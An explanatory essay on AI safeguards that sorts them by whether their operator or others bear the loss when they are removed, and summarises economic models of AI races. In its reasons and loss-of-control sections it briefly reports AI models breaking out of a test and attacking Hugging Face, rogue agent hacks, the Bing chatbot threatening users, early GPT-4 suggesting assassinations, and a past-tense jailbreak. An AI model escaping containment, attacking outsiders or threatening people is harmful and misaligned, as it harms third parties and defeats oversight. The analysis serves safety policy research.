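# Which AI safeguards protect their own operator and which protect only others

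## Who bears the loss when a safeguard is removed

A safeguard is any device, rule or practice that makes harm from a system less likely or less severe. A cluster shell, which scatters dozens of small bombs called bomblets over a target, can have two safeguards that protect different people. An interlock in the fuze stops the shell from arming while it is still close to the crew that fired it. A limit on duds, the bomblets that fail to explode on landing, protects whoever crosses the ground later, often a civilian. The United States military's fuze standard, *MIL-STD-1316E*, counts interlock failures only up to the point where friendly forces no longer need protection, and the Defense Standardization Program (2026) still lists the standard as a guide for armed drones. By contrast, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cluster Munitions* (2019), the Pentagon in 2017 essentially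 reversed a 2008 policy that cluster munitions used after 2018 must leave less than 1% of their bomblets unexploded.

AI companies make similar choices when they decide how closely to guard their models against theft, or how long to test them for dangers to the public. In each case the operator, meaning the company, army or network that runs the system, decides whether a safeguard stays. The removal test identifies who would bear the added loss if the operator removed that safeguard and changed nothing else. If two devices guard against the same accident, removing just one may add little loss, and the test measures only that added loss.

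The loss can fall on the operator, on a rival (another organisation competing for the same market, lead or military advantage) or on a third party (anyone else, including customers). A safeguard is self-protecting if the loss from removing it falls mainly on the operator, other-protecting if it falls mainly on rivals or third parties, and mixed if both the operator and others lose substantially. Baggage screening is mixed because an airline that stops screening endangers its own aircraft and those of the airlines to which it transfers luggage. *Interdependent Security* (Kunreuther and Heal, 2002) points out that the bomb that destroyed Pan Am flight 103 in 1988 entered the system through another airline.

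*Normal Accidents* (Charles Perrow, 1984) sorts the victims of high-risk technology into four groups: the people at the controls, other staff and users such as ship passengers, bystanders, and future generations. Perrow observed that victims further down this list are far more numerous and know less about the risks they run. The list covers bodily harm and leaves out rivals, while the removal test covers losses of every kind, including money and military advantage.

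The private share is the fraction of the expected loss (the size of the loss times its chance) added by removing a safeguard that the operator would bear. The rest is an externality, an effect of a decision on people who did not make it. The private share can change while the safeguard stays the same, because the operator bears part of other people's losses when customers buy elsewhere after an accident or courts award damages. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, doubt that these pressures work well for AI, because buyers cannot easily judge the safety of a complex model and some harms, such as a general loss of trust in online sources, are too diffuse to pin on one company. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, showed that the effect of liability is also limited, because a firm treats liability above its assets as if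 it equalled its assets.

The hypothesis is that safeguards that protect their operator survive competition better than those that protect only others. Computer security researchers proposed something close to it two decades ago. Anderson and Moore wrote in *The Economics of Information Security* that systems are especially prone to failure when the person guarding them is not the person who suffers if they fail. In *Why Information Security is Hard*, Anderson repeats the economist Hal Varian's example of a computer owner who might happily spend $100 on software that protects the machine, but hardly $1 on software that stops it from attacking Amazon or Microsoft. Those sums are guesses, and the example doesn't show the effect of competition because the computer owner has no competitors.

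The spread of security protocols is better evidence, although it concerns adopting safeguards rather than removing them. Anderson and Moore attribute the wide use of SSH and IPsec, two ways of encrypting traffic between computers, to the immediate benefit each adopting firm got inside its own network. Secure versions of the internet's naming and routing systems also existed, but in 2006 getting firms to adopt them was still an open problem.

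### The decision rule

Suppose an operator looks only to its own interest. It keeps a safeguard when

Δp × L_own > c + Δw × V

On the left, Δp is the added chance of an accident after removal, and L_own is the operator's own loss from that accident. On the right, c is the cost that removal saves, V is the value of the prize, and Δw is how much the operator's chance of winning rises when it moves effort from safety to speed or performance. Δw represents competitive pressure. It is low for a firm with a long lead and can be high for two firms that are nearly level.

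Suppose a safeguard costs $50 million, and removing it adds two percentage points to the chance of a $10 billion accident. Keeping it reduces the total expected loss by $200 million. An operator that would bear $1 billion of the accident's cost saves only $20 million in expected losses by keeping the safeguard, so it removes it. An operator that would bear $5 billion saves $100 million, so it keeps it. Now suppose removing the safeguard also raises the operator's chance of winning a $4 billion prize by three percentage points, which is worth $120 million. Keeping the safeguard then costs the operator $170 million in total, so it removes the safeguard even though it would bear half the loss from an accident.

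| Operator's own loss | Private share | Expected loss avoided | Price of keeping | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1bn, no contest | 10% | $20m | $50m | Remove |
| $5bn, no contest | 50% | $100m | $50m | Keep |
| $5bn, $4bn prize | 50% | $100m | $170m | Remove |
| $10bn, $4bn prize | 100% | $200m | $170m | Keep |

The break-even private share is the price of keeping the safeguard divided by the $200 million total. It is 25% with no contest and 85% with the prize. Competition therefore removes safeguards with a low private share first, as the hypothesis predicts, but it can also remove those whose operator bears the entire loss. If removal gained the operator four points instead of three, the price of keeping the safeguard would reach $210 million, more than the total loss, and even that operator would drop it. Perrow thought something like this had happened in commercial aviation. Airlines'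 profits depend on safety, yet he judged that competitive pressure had kept the industry from improving its record.

The $120 million is also a private gain rather than a social one, at least where the prize is worth the same whoever wins it, because improving one competitor's chance of winning lowers the others' chances. Askell and colleagues describe how firms that fall behind then have reason to cut their own safety work. Formal models of AI races start from this dynamic. It depends on a real advantage in coming first, which Askell and colleagues concede may not exist for AI, since latecomers can learn from the leader's research and mistakes.

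Lawyers will know a similar inequality from *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947), in which the American judge Learned Hand used it to decide whether a barge's owner had taken proper care. The barge broke loose in New York harbour in January 1944, struck a tanker's propeller and sank with its cargo of flour. The attendant, who might have raised the alarm, had been away for 21 hours. Under Hand's formula, an owner who omits a precaution is liable when the burden of the precaution is less than the probability of an accident times the resulting injury.

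The injury in Hand's formula includes damage to other people's vessels, which L_own excludes unless someone makes the operator pay for it. The two calculations conflict in the first row of the table. A court using Hand's formula would compare $50 million with $200 million and call the removal negligent, while the operator compares $50 million with $20 million and goes ahead.

### Stakes inside the operator, and dangers from outside it

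The rule treats the operator as a single person, but the people within an army or a company can bear different losses. The interlock counts as self-protecting because the army runs the gun. In an accident, however, the crew would die, while the procurement officials who choose the fuze would face lost equipment and an inquiry. A company's shareholders can ordinarily lose no more than they invested, and an executive might collect a bonus for an early launch and leave before the accident happens. A safeguard can therefore benefit the organisation as a whole and still have no defender among the people who decide whether to keep it.

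Askell and colleagues argue that companies consist of people who care what their products do to others, and that employees at technology firms have made this clear to their managers. Askell and colleagues treat the purely profit-seeking firm as a worst case, and warn that describing companies that way can help make it true. On this view, some safeguards that protect only others will last longer than the inequality predicts, because staff or founders want them and will accept the cost.

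An operator also gains less from its own caution if it thinks a rival will cause the same disaster anyway. Kunreuther and Heal worked this out for two airlines deciding whether to screen bags. Let p be the chance that an airline without screening takes on a bomb in its own passengers' luggage, q the chance that a bomb reaches it from the other airline if that airline does not screen, and L the loss from an explosion. Screening costs c and removes the danger from bags checked in with the airline, but not from bags transferred from the other one.

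If the other airline screens, screening is worthwhile when its cost c is less than pL, where p is the chance that a bomb is loaded directly and L is the loss. If the other airline does not screen, c must be less than pL(1 − q), where q is the chance that a bomb arrives by transfer. This threshold is lower because the model counts the disaster only once, so keeping out one bomb saves nothing if another arrives by transfer. Kunreuther and Heal set p at 10%, q at 20%, L at 1,000 and c at 95. Screening is then worth 100 to an airline if the other screens and 80 if it does not. Since the cost lies between those figures, either both airlines screen or neither does, and in both cases neither airline has a reason to change course alone. With ten airlines and the same numbers, the lower figure is about 82.

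The same discount applies to the example in the table. The operator with $5 billion at stake gains $100 million from its safeguard if nobody else can cause the accident. If it thinks there is a 50% chance that a rival will cause the accident regardless, the gain falls to $50 million, which only just covers the safeguard's cost. If it thinks the chance is any higher, it removes the safeguard even when there is no prize to win.

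This weakens self-protecting safeguards in particular, but only those against disasters that would strike the operator no matter who caused them. No rival can set off a shell inside another army's gun, so the interlock keeps its full value. A precaution against an AI catastrophe that would ruin every developer loses some of its value, because another developer could still cause the catastrophe. The effect also works in reverse, since each airline that starts screening makes screening more worthwhile for the rest. A sequel, *You Only Die Once*, extends the analysis to parties that differ from one another and to problems as different as vaccination and bankruptcy risk.

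### What a fair test needs

A fair study would compare safeguards at one operator under one level of competitive pressure. The safeguards would differ in whom they protect but require similar amounts of money and time. Time matters because a test that delays a launch by three months may need no more staff than a background check, but in a close race it sets the operator back far more.

The accidents should also be of similar size, because an operator responds to the amount it would lose, not the fraction of the loss it bears. If Δp is 2%, removing a safeguard adds $20 million to the expected losses of an operator that bears a tenth of a $10 billion loss, but only $9 million to those of one that bears nine-tenths of a $500 million loss. Under the rule, the first safeguard should last longer, although a comparison of private shares alone would suggest the second.

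The test also needs a record of which safeguards the operator kept, and budgets are a poor substitute for one. American banks had to refund a disputed cash-machine withdrawal unless they could show that the customer was wrong, while British banks could generally refuse by insisting that their systems were secure. Yet British banks spent more on security than American ones and suffered more fraud. Anderson and Moore attribute this to staff growing careless because they knew that nobody would take complaints seriously. The difference in fraud supports the hypothesis, but the difference in spending counts against it. The comparison also falls short of a fair test because it involves different banks in different countries.

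Legal duty is probably the hardest confounder to remove. Damages and fines raise L_own, so they work through the mechanism that the hypothesis describes. But a licence condition that an inspector enforces before launch leaves the operator no choice, so the safeguard's continued presence is little evidence about incentives. Real industries face both kinds of legal duty. Askell and colleagues, for example, attribute the absence of a race to the bottom on drug safety to a combination of regulation, liability and market forces, but do not estimate how much each contributes.

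Visibility can mislead in a similar way. An army might keep the interlock because its absence would be obvious, whoever the victims were. When a shell explodes in the gun, everyone present knows what happened and whose shell it was. But unexploded bomblets can stay dangerous for decades, and by the time one kills a farmer, few people may be able to say who fired it.

Some safeguards are also harder to remove than others. Removing an interlock means redesigning the fuze it is built into, whereas a deputy secretary of defence undid the dud limit with a memorandum, as the Congressional Research Service records. Similarly, an AI company needs only an afternoon to switch off a filter that screens a model's answers, but it has to train the model further to undo a learned habit of refusal, even if both safeguards protect the same people.

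## Sorting AI safeguards by whom they protect

The table below applies the removal test to twelve safeguards that AI companies use or have promised. The private shares are judgements, since no one has the data to calculate them. A high rating means the operator would probably bear more than half of the added loss, a low rating means it would probably bear less than about a tenth, and a middling rating means anything in between. The operator may be a developer, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, or a firm that uses a developer's model in its business. An agent is a model that carries out tasks by itself, such as answering email or paying invoices.

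| Safeguard | What it does | Who loses if it goes | Private share | What could change the share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defences against prompt injection | Stop a model from obeying hidden instructions in what it reads | The firm using the model, and its customers | High | Falls if attackers turn the model on outsiders |
| Limits on agents | Restrict the files, accounts and tools an agent can use | The firm whose systems the agent works in | High | Falls as agents reach other people's systems |
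| Model weight security | Keeps thieves from copying the model | The developer, and victims of the stolen copy | Middling | Falls as the model becomes more dangerous |
| Alignment training | Trains a model to act as its developer intends | Developer and customers for everyday failures, the public for rare severe ones | Middling | Rises if buyers can see hidden failures |
| Pre-release testing | Looks for faults and dangerous abilities before launch | The developer for faults, the public for dangerous abilities | Middling | Rises if buyers or insurers demand the results |
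| Protections for users in distress | Detect signs of a crisis and point the user to help | Users and their families | Middling | Rises with lawsuits and press coverage |
| Filters against biological and cyber misuse | Block requests for help with pathogens or hacking | Victims of attacks | Low | Rises if investigators can trace attacks to a model |
| Customer screening | Checks who is buying access to risky abilities | Victims of attacks | Low | Rises if sellers must answer for their buyers |
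| Labels on AI-made content | Show that a machine made a text, image or recording | People whom fakes deceive or depict | Low | Rises if websites reject unlabelled material |
| Incident reporting | Tells authorities and other companies about failures | Rivals and the public | Low | Rises with penalties for silence |
| Limits on military use | Forbid some military uses by contract | People whom armed forces target or watch | Low | Rises if staff or customers would leave |
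| Commitments to pause | Promise to stop development if danger outruns safeguards | Rivals and the public | Low | Rises if rivals would drop their own promises in reply |

### Reasons for the ratings

Defences against prompt injection and limits on agents rate high because they guard the operator's own property. If an attacker hides an instruction in an email and a company's agent obeys it by sending money, the company loses that money. A developer that sells agents to other firms doesn't bear this loss directly, but its customers would soon notice the missing money and blame the developer.

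When a model's weights are stolen, its developer loses the lead it spent money to gain. The theft also endangers people who never dealt with the developer, because the thief can retrain the copy. Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023), in *Safeguarding the safeguards*, report that anyone who has a language model's weights can remove most of its safety features with a few hundred dollars and consumer-grade computers. Weight security therefore gets a middle rating, between safeguards that protect their operator and those that protect only others.

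Testing rates in the middle because it finds different kinds of problems. Tests that catch crashes and wrong answers spare the developer complaints. Tests for dangerous abilities, such as skill in designing pathogens, mostly protect other people, and on their own they would rate low. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) points out that developers may even prefer easy tests, because a failed test could hurt a company's reputation.

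Protections for users in distress are harder to classify. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) cites company data in which about 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users, or some 490,000 people, showed signs consistent with an acute crisis such as psychosis or mania. It finds no clear evidence that chatbots cause any particular mental health condition. Any harm falls first on the user, but a record of the conversation can link it to a single company, so the operator can bear part of the loss through lawsuits and bad publicity.

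The victim of a fake image or a cyberattack may never learn which AI model was involved, and there is rarely a record linking the model to the harm. Labels on AI-generated content, misuse filters and customer screening therefore rate low on protecting their operator. Screening also turns away paying customers, whom a competitor may accept. Incident reporting rates low because a company can avoid embarrassment by staying silent, even though rivals and the public then miss a warning.

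Limits on military use mainly protect people who have no contract with the developer, and keeping them can be expensive. According to an account from Fudan University, Anthropic refused in early 2026 to delete such limits from its contract with the US Department of Defense. On 27 February the president directed federal agencies to suspend their use of the company's technology, and the defence secretary designated Anthropic a supply chain risk. In the decision rule, the resulting losses are part of the cost of keeping the safeguard and do not change the private share. That share is still above zero because the limits had become part of Anthropic's brand.

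### Alignment work that the market supplies, and work that it does not

Alignment training is partly a way of making a better product. Most commonly, people rate a model's answers and the developer trains it to give the kind they prefer. Guest and colleagues note that this technique improves summaries and teaches models to decline harmful requests. Customers notice when a model ignores instructions, invents a company's refund policy or turns abusive. In 2023, Microsoft's newly launched Bing chatbot threatened users under the name Sydney. Delaney and colleagues cite the damage to Microsoft's reputation as a reason for companies to invest in more reliable models.

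Competition can lead firms to spend more on safeguards that reduce their own accident costs. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models one developer that supplies several competing firms, such as travel agencies whose chatbots might give customers bad legal advice about cancellations. Each accident adds to a firm's costs. A firm that trains its chatbot to make fewer mistakes can therefore take sales from the others, and the firms generally spend more on safety than would maximise their joint profit. The developer may spend too little, because the fees it negotiates do not capture the full value of its safety work to the firms. Tsoy limits the model to lower-impact errors, excluding catastrophes.

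Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, makes nearly the same distinction. Competition should lead developers to work hard on preventing accidents that are frequent and cost customers money, or that put buyers off. A developer that stopped its model from inventing facts, for example, could sell to banks that now hold back. Work on preventing rare catastrophes brings no such reliable advantage, because a buyer comparing two models cannot tell which is less likely to cause one.

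Some frequent failures are also hard to see. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which language models trained to sound warm and empathetic became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice. These models still scored about as well on standard tests as more reliable models, and a customer might well prefer them. Developers can miss such failures too, and Askell and colleagues observe that a company with wrong information about its own product will invest less in safety than its customers want.

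In other cases the customer gets exactly what they asked for and someone else suffers. Guest and colleagues recount that OpenAI first trained GPT-4 to be as helpful as possible and only afterwards to be harmless. When a tester of the early version posed as an anti-AI radical, the model suggested assassinating leaders in the field and named them. A malicious customer would have been satisfied with that version, though nobody has suggested that OpenAI meant to release it.

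Published research gives a rough picture of what companies choose to work on. Delaney and colleagues sorted 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI produced between January 2022 and July 2024. Thirty-one were about better use of human feedback, which makes models more useful. Three were about models' tendency to seek power. One was about small models that researchers make deceptive to study them, and none were about containing a model that works against its developer. Companies may avoid research on deceptive models partly because a court could more easily find them negligent if they had known of a danger.

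The count leaves out unpublished work, and research on containment had only just begun. Nineteen of the papers also fit the hypothesis poorly, because they are about explaining the inner workings of models, which customers barely notice. Anthropic wrote most of them, and Delaney and colleagues suggest that its values and history may explain this better than commercial incentives do.

Alignment work that the market supplies can increase the danger, an effect Guest and colleagues call the dangerous valley. Suppose a developer would gain $2 billion by releasing a model and would bear $10 billion of the losses from a $100 billion catastrophe. It releases the model if the chance of catastrophe is below 20%. If society as a whole would gain $5 billion, the release is worthwhile for society only if that chance is below 5%. Training that cuts the risk from 30% to 15% therefore leads the developer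 to release a model it would otherwise have withheld, which leaves society worse off.

### Misuse filters and the company's reputation

A filter against biological or cyber misuse protects strangers from the company's customers. Customers who want help with an attack will not complain if the company removes the filter, and some biologists and security researchers will welcome fewer refusals. But according to Bengio and colleagues, several companies added safeguards to the models they released in 2025, after testing failed to rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. The companies' likely reasons include fear for their reputation, the convictions of staff and the prospect of regulation.

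Reputation adds more to the private share when people can trace an attack to a model. Suppose an attack costs its victims $10 billion, and the company would lose $2 billion in business if the public learned that its model had helped. If the chance of discovery is one in four, the company's expected loss is $500 million, or about 5% of the total. If discovery is certain, its share rises to 17%, which would make the filter middling. But tracing is difficult. Bengio and colleagues note that harms are hard to link to particular design choices and that responsibility is spread among developers, the firms that build on their models, and users.

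A company worried only about its reputation has good reason to block obvious harmful requests, but less reason to pay for a filter that would withstand a patient expert. A journalist who types an obvious request for a nerve agent and gets a refusal will probably report that the filter works. But researchers have bypassed models' safety training just by putting a harmful request into the past tense.

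### Loss of control

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit vulnerable software when the models broke out of the test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) recounts that Hugging Face reported the attack to the police before it knew who was responsible. Restrictions on agents usually protect the firm that runs them, but here the immediate harm, though limited, fell on an outsider.

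OpenAI also suffered, pausing some training for two weeks, and Anthropic paused training of unreleased models for several weeks after incidents of its own, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*. Both companies then built tools to stop such behaviour. OpenAI's tool alerts staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity and pauses the model if they cannot resolve the alert in that time. Visible accidents can thus give a company its own reason to adopt safeguards that customers had not demanded.

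The operator bears a smaller share of the loss in a much larger accident, because a company cannot lose more than it is worth. Suppose a developer worth $1 trillion causes a catastrophe that destroys it and costs everyone else $20 trillion. The developer bears less than 5% of the total loss. A safeguard that reduces the chance of the catastrophe by a tenth of a percentage point is still worth $1 billion to the developer. But if dropping the safeguard raised its chance of winning a $1 trillion prize by the same amount, the developer would have no selfish reason to keep it, even though the safeguard would be worth $21 billion to the world.

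Executives and staff might see the safeguard differently from shareholders, since a catastrophe could kill them too. That gives them a personal motive to keep it, but as with the airlines, the motive weakens if they expect a rival to cause the disaster anyway.

### Safeguards that protect rivals

One company's accident can turn the public and lawmakers against a whole industry. Trout uses nuclear power as the model. The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania led to a backlash that hurt profits and slowed growth across the American industry. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Japan shut down nearly all its reactors for several years. American plant owners realised that they were "hostages of each other". When the owner of Three Mile Island sued the reactor's manufacturer and damaging details began to emerge, other owners pressed for a settlement. The industry also set up an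 institute to inspect its members' plants. Trout considers the institute unusually effective, but adds that it relies on a federal regulator that can revoke licences.

The Hugging Face attack had a similar but milder effect. A day after OpenAI disclosed it, *Researchers and policymakers worry about AI models breaking containment* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reported renewed calls for regulation. More than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta then signed a letter asking the US government to help build a mechanism that could slow the most advanced AI development if needed. Such a mechanism could slow all four companies, although Nolan describes incidents at only two. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter, so the mechanism would not be purely a loss to them.

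If one of five equal-sized companies carelessly causes a loss of public trust that all five share evenly, it bears a fifth of the loss and its rivals bear the rest. Trout expects this to tempt companies to cut corners and rely on others' caution. When the public blames the company instead of the technology, however, its rivals gain. For example, a chatbot that insults its users probably sends them to a competitor. Safeguards are therefore most likely to protect rivals when they prevent accidents severe or strange enough to discredit AI in general.

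A company's commitment to pause protects its rivals by slowing the race. While one leading company has promised to stop at a certain level of danger, the others can be more careful without falling as far behind. If that company withdraws its promise, competitive pressure rises for all of them. Anthropic hoped that its Responsible Scaling Policy, which originally contained such a promise, would start a "race to the top" in which other companies adopted similar policies.

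Anthropic has since dropped the promise. According to Semafor, an executive said unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the Centre for the Governance of AI, notes that the revised policy also commits Anthropic to match competitors' safeguards when they are more effective and cost about the same. Under that rule, Anthropic no longer has to match a strong safeguard once a competitor drops it, so one removal can lead to another.

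### The objection that every safeguard is mixed

A critic could object that almost every safeguard in the table protects both the operator and others. Any serious accident somewhat damages the operator's reputation, and a hijacked agent can hurt outsiders as well as its owner. If the categories are this loose, a defender of the hypothesis could explain any result afterwards by calling the safeguards that survived self-protecting and those that disappeared other-protecting.

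The premise is largely right, but the operator's share of the loss is a matter of degree, and one can rank safeguards without knowing the exact shares. Defences against prompt injection clearly rank above labels on AI-made content, because a company bears a larger part of the loss when its own agent empties its bank account than when a stranger falls for a fake video. Neighbouring ratings are much less secure. A reader could reasonably move protections for users in distress down to low, or move cyber filters up to middling because investigators trace some attacks. There is a real risk of adjusting the ratings to explain the results, and the remedy is to set them before looking at which safeguards lasted.

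Mixed safeguards also allow comparisons within a single company. Alignment training is the best candidate because a developer can use similar staff, methods and computers to work on failures that customers notice and failures they do not. If the hypothesis is right, a developer under growing pressure should cut work on hidden and rare failures first.

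## What economic models of AI races predict

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield begin with the ordinary product-safety argument that markets reward safety buyers can see, but nobody pays a firm extra to protect people who never buy the product.

This argument leaves out what a developer loses by falling behind in a race, which is the starting point for formal models of AI development. The models differ in who suffers the disaster, so comparing them shows whether competition still reduces safety when the careless developer bears the loss itself.

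### Disasters that hit everyone, and disasters that hit only the careless

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman assume that a disaster hits every team. Each team has a skill level and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest skill minus safety wins, and its safety level is the chance that its AI causes no disaster. A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if anyone causes a disaster, and 1 − e if another team wins safely, where e is enmity, or how much a team minds losing to a rival.

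Suppose the teams know each other's skill and the leader is ahead by d. If the leader chooses safety s, the second team can win by choosing slightly less than s − d. Its expected payoff is then about s − d, compared with s(1 − e) if it lets the leader win. The second team does better by undercutting whenever s exceeds d/e, so d/e is the most safety the leader can choose without being undercut. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity (e) of 0.5, the leader chooses safety of 0.4 and runs a 60% risk of a disaster in which it would lose everything. With a lead of 0.5, it could take every precaution and still win.

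*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a race in which a player's carelessness can cause losses only to that player. Players race through a number of rounds towards a large prize, and the fastest in each round gets a small benefit. A safe player takes precautions, which reduce its payoff, and moves at speed 1. An unsafe player skips them and moves at a higher speed s, but with probability p it has a setback and loses everything it has gained.

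When the prize is large and close, the small benefits and the cost of precautions hardly matter. The table gives each player's expected gain per round for s = 1.5 and p = 60%, scaled so that the whole prize is worth 100 per round to a safe player.

| | Opponent is safe | Opponent is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe player gets | 50 | 0 |
| Unsafe player gets | 60 | 30 |

Two safe players split a prize worth 100, so each gets 50. An unsafe player who meets a safe one takes the whole prize 1.5 times as fast, which would be worth 150, but keeps it only 40% of the time, so the expected payoff is 60. Two unsafe players split that and get 30 each. Being unsafe is therefore the better choice whatever the opponent does, although both players would be better off if both were safe.

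Han and colleagues modelled a population of 100 players who tend to copy whoever is doing well. Unsafe play spreads when the accident risk p is below 1 − 1/(3s), which is 78% at this speed s. Safe play is better for the group when p is above 1 − 1/s, or 33%. Between 33% and 78%, players drop their precautions even though the accidents harm only them and they would all do better by keeping the precautions. Above 78%, the danger to themselves is enough to make them play safe.

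A disaster in this model destroys only a player's winnings from the race, so a player who expects to finish last has almost nothing to lose. An established company has more to lose. If the disaster also destroyed an existing business worth 20 on the table's scale, an unsafe player facing a safe one would expect 60 − 12 = 48, less than the 50 it gets by staying safe. Two safe players would then both stay safe, but two unsafe players would still both stay unsafe.

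Han and colleagues report that their conclusions stay the same when the setback also hits other players in the race, which fits the hypothesis poorly. In a short race for a big prize, whether the loss is private or shared apparently matters little, probably because the players who fall behind have so little left to lose. In a long race, the benefits from each round outweigh the distant prize, and safe play wins at the same 60% risk. Later experiments tested this design on people.

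### Separating the prize from the danger to others

A racing developer hurries both because it wants the prize and because some of the danger it creates falls on others. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) calculates how much each reason contributes. In the model, three equal labs go through a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses what share of its computing power to spend on making its models more capable. A fixed 5% goes to safety research, and the rest goes to serving customers.

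Knowledge about safety builds up each month, so a slower lab reaches each dangerous stage better prepared but also spends longer there. A catastrophe at any lab destroys all three labs. Otherwise, each lab keeps its ordinary business, and one also wins a prize worth three times that business. A one-year head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by 2.5, which raises its chance of beating two equally advanced rivals from 33% to 55%.

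Gan asks how much one more month of delay must reduce the total hazard to be worth accepting. The total hazard is the monthly rate of catastrophe added up over the whole period.

- For the three labs acting together, delay costs 0.25% of their value, because they discount future income at that monthly rate. Some lab will win the prize anyway. They accept the month if it reduces the hazard by at least 0.25 percentage points.
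- A lab acting alone loses the same 0.25%, plus 2.5% because its chance of winning falls. Its total cost is 2.75%.
- That lab's delay makes only its own models safer, and they account for a third of the industry's hazard. To be worth 2.75% to the lab, a month's delay would have to reduce the hazard by three times as much if all the labs took it, or about 8.3 points.

The racing lab's threshold is Nr + κ(N − 1)π, where N is the number of labs, r is the discount rate, κ measures how much a month's lead improves the odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of the industry's total value. The first term reflects discounting and the danger passed to other labs, and the second reflects the contest. With Gan's figures, the two terms are 0.75% and 7.5%. Their sum is 33 times the threshold for labs acting together, so racing labs reject many delays that would benefit all three.

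Gan then removes the two forces one at a time. The table covers two scenarios, in which the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 75% or 25%. The research shares and durations are for the 75% scenario.

| Case | Computing power spent on capability | Takeoff period | Risk (75% scenario) | Risk (25% scenario) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary race | 50% | 18 months | 75% | 25% |
| Prize remains, but each lab counts all the danger it adds | 3.1% | about 37 months | 33% | about 8% |
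| No contest, but each lab counts a third of the danger it adds | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% | about 10% |
| Common rule for all labs | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% | 4% |

A common rule would cut the risk in the first scenario by 69 percentage points, from 75% to 6%. How much of that reduction comes from removing the contest depends on the order of the changes. If the contest is removed first, the risk falls to 12%, which is 91% of the reduction. If each lab first has to count all the danger it adds, the risk falls to 33%, and removing the contest afterwards accounts for the remaining 39% of the reduction. Averaged over the two orders, removing the contest accounts for 65%.

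The share of the risk attributed to the contest depends on which force is removed first, because the two forces multiply each other. A lab that counts only a third of the danger behaves as if every benefit of speed, including its better chance of the prize, were three times as large. In the 25% scenario, removing the contest first closes 69% of the gap, and removing it second closes 20%. The average is 44%, so in that scenario the danger passed to other labs explains more of the gap than the contest does.

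These percentages rest on assumptions, not measurements of real companies. The 18 months, the 75% risk and the three labs come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumed that racing labs spend half their computing power on capability research, then chose the contest strength that produced that figure. This method therefore attributes to the contest all the haste that discounting and shared danger cannot explain, including any haste caused by labs underestimating the danger.

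The method stops working when the full-speed risk is below about 12%, because discounting and shared danger alone then push the labs past the assumed speed. Gan notes that surveys of AI researchers have found median estimates of 5 to 10%. Those surveys did not ask about a full-speed takeoff, so their figures should probably be lower than the full-speed risk used in the model. Still, someone who accepts the survey figures has little reason to believe that the race causes most of the risk.

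Gan's externality also covers only losses to the other labs. It excludes harm to the public and the benefits consumers would get from faster progress. A developer's private share of the whole loss, including harm to the public, would be far below a third.

### Restraint by one lab, and safety for all of them

A commitment to pause mainly protects others, and in this model it achieves little if only one lab makes it. If one lab slows to the pace of the common rule, the other two reduce their capability research from 50% to 35% of computing power. The risk of catastrophe then falls from 75% to 57%, about a quarter of the reduction a common rule would bring.

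Labs also offset much of the benefit of more safety work by speeding up capability research. When Gan raises the share of computing power for safety research from 5% to 25% at every lab, the labs put all their remaining computing power into capability research, and the risk falls to 54%. Under a common rule with the same amount of safety research, it would be 4%. The model exaggerates this response because serving customers earns nothing in it, so a lab loses nothing by stopping. The mechanism is still plausible, since a lab that feels safer has less reason to go slowly. Gan does not expect the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on safety controls and audits, to slow the race, because it sets no limit on speed and each lab would still gain as much from going faster.

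If every lab immediately published all its capability findings, the labs would slow to the pace they would keep under a common rule, because none could get ahead and each lab's research would bring the shared danger closer. In practice, labs publish late and leave things out, and foreign competitors can also read what they publish.

### The number of competitors

Each additional competitor gives a lab one more rival to beat. In Gan's first scenario, two labs use 11% of their computing power for capability research and run a 53% risk of catastrophe. Four labs use 95% and run an 81% risk. This calculation divides the same total danger among more labs. If each new lab instead adds a fixed amount of danger, research per lab can fall as the number of labs grows, but total risk still rises in every case Gan calculated, from one lab to five.

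*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) reaches a similar result in a different way. In its model, firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people, divide limited resources between speed and safety. When a fixed pool of resources is split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed, and catastrophe becomes more likely if AGI arrives.

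When the number of firms exceeds a critical level, they race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda's explanation, reported by UChicago Harris (2026), is that a catastrophe caused by another firm would hurt them anyway, so they may as well take part and hope to win. The same reasoning discouraged the airlines in Kunreuther and Heal's model from screening bags.

The remedy also depends on the number of competitors. Giving each firm more resources can make AGI safer when there are few firms, because they spend some of the money on safety, but it raises the risk in a crowded market. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues therefore find that mergers can sometimes improve welfare, as can a cautious public project.

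### When profit-seeking firms slow down

Firms that care only about profit may still slow down without a government telling them to. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change their speed at any moment. Safety knowledge advances steadily, but more slowly than the firms can. There is no danger as long as neither firm's technology gets ahead of safety knowledge. If either firm's technology does, a disaster can permanently end both firms' profits.

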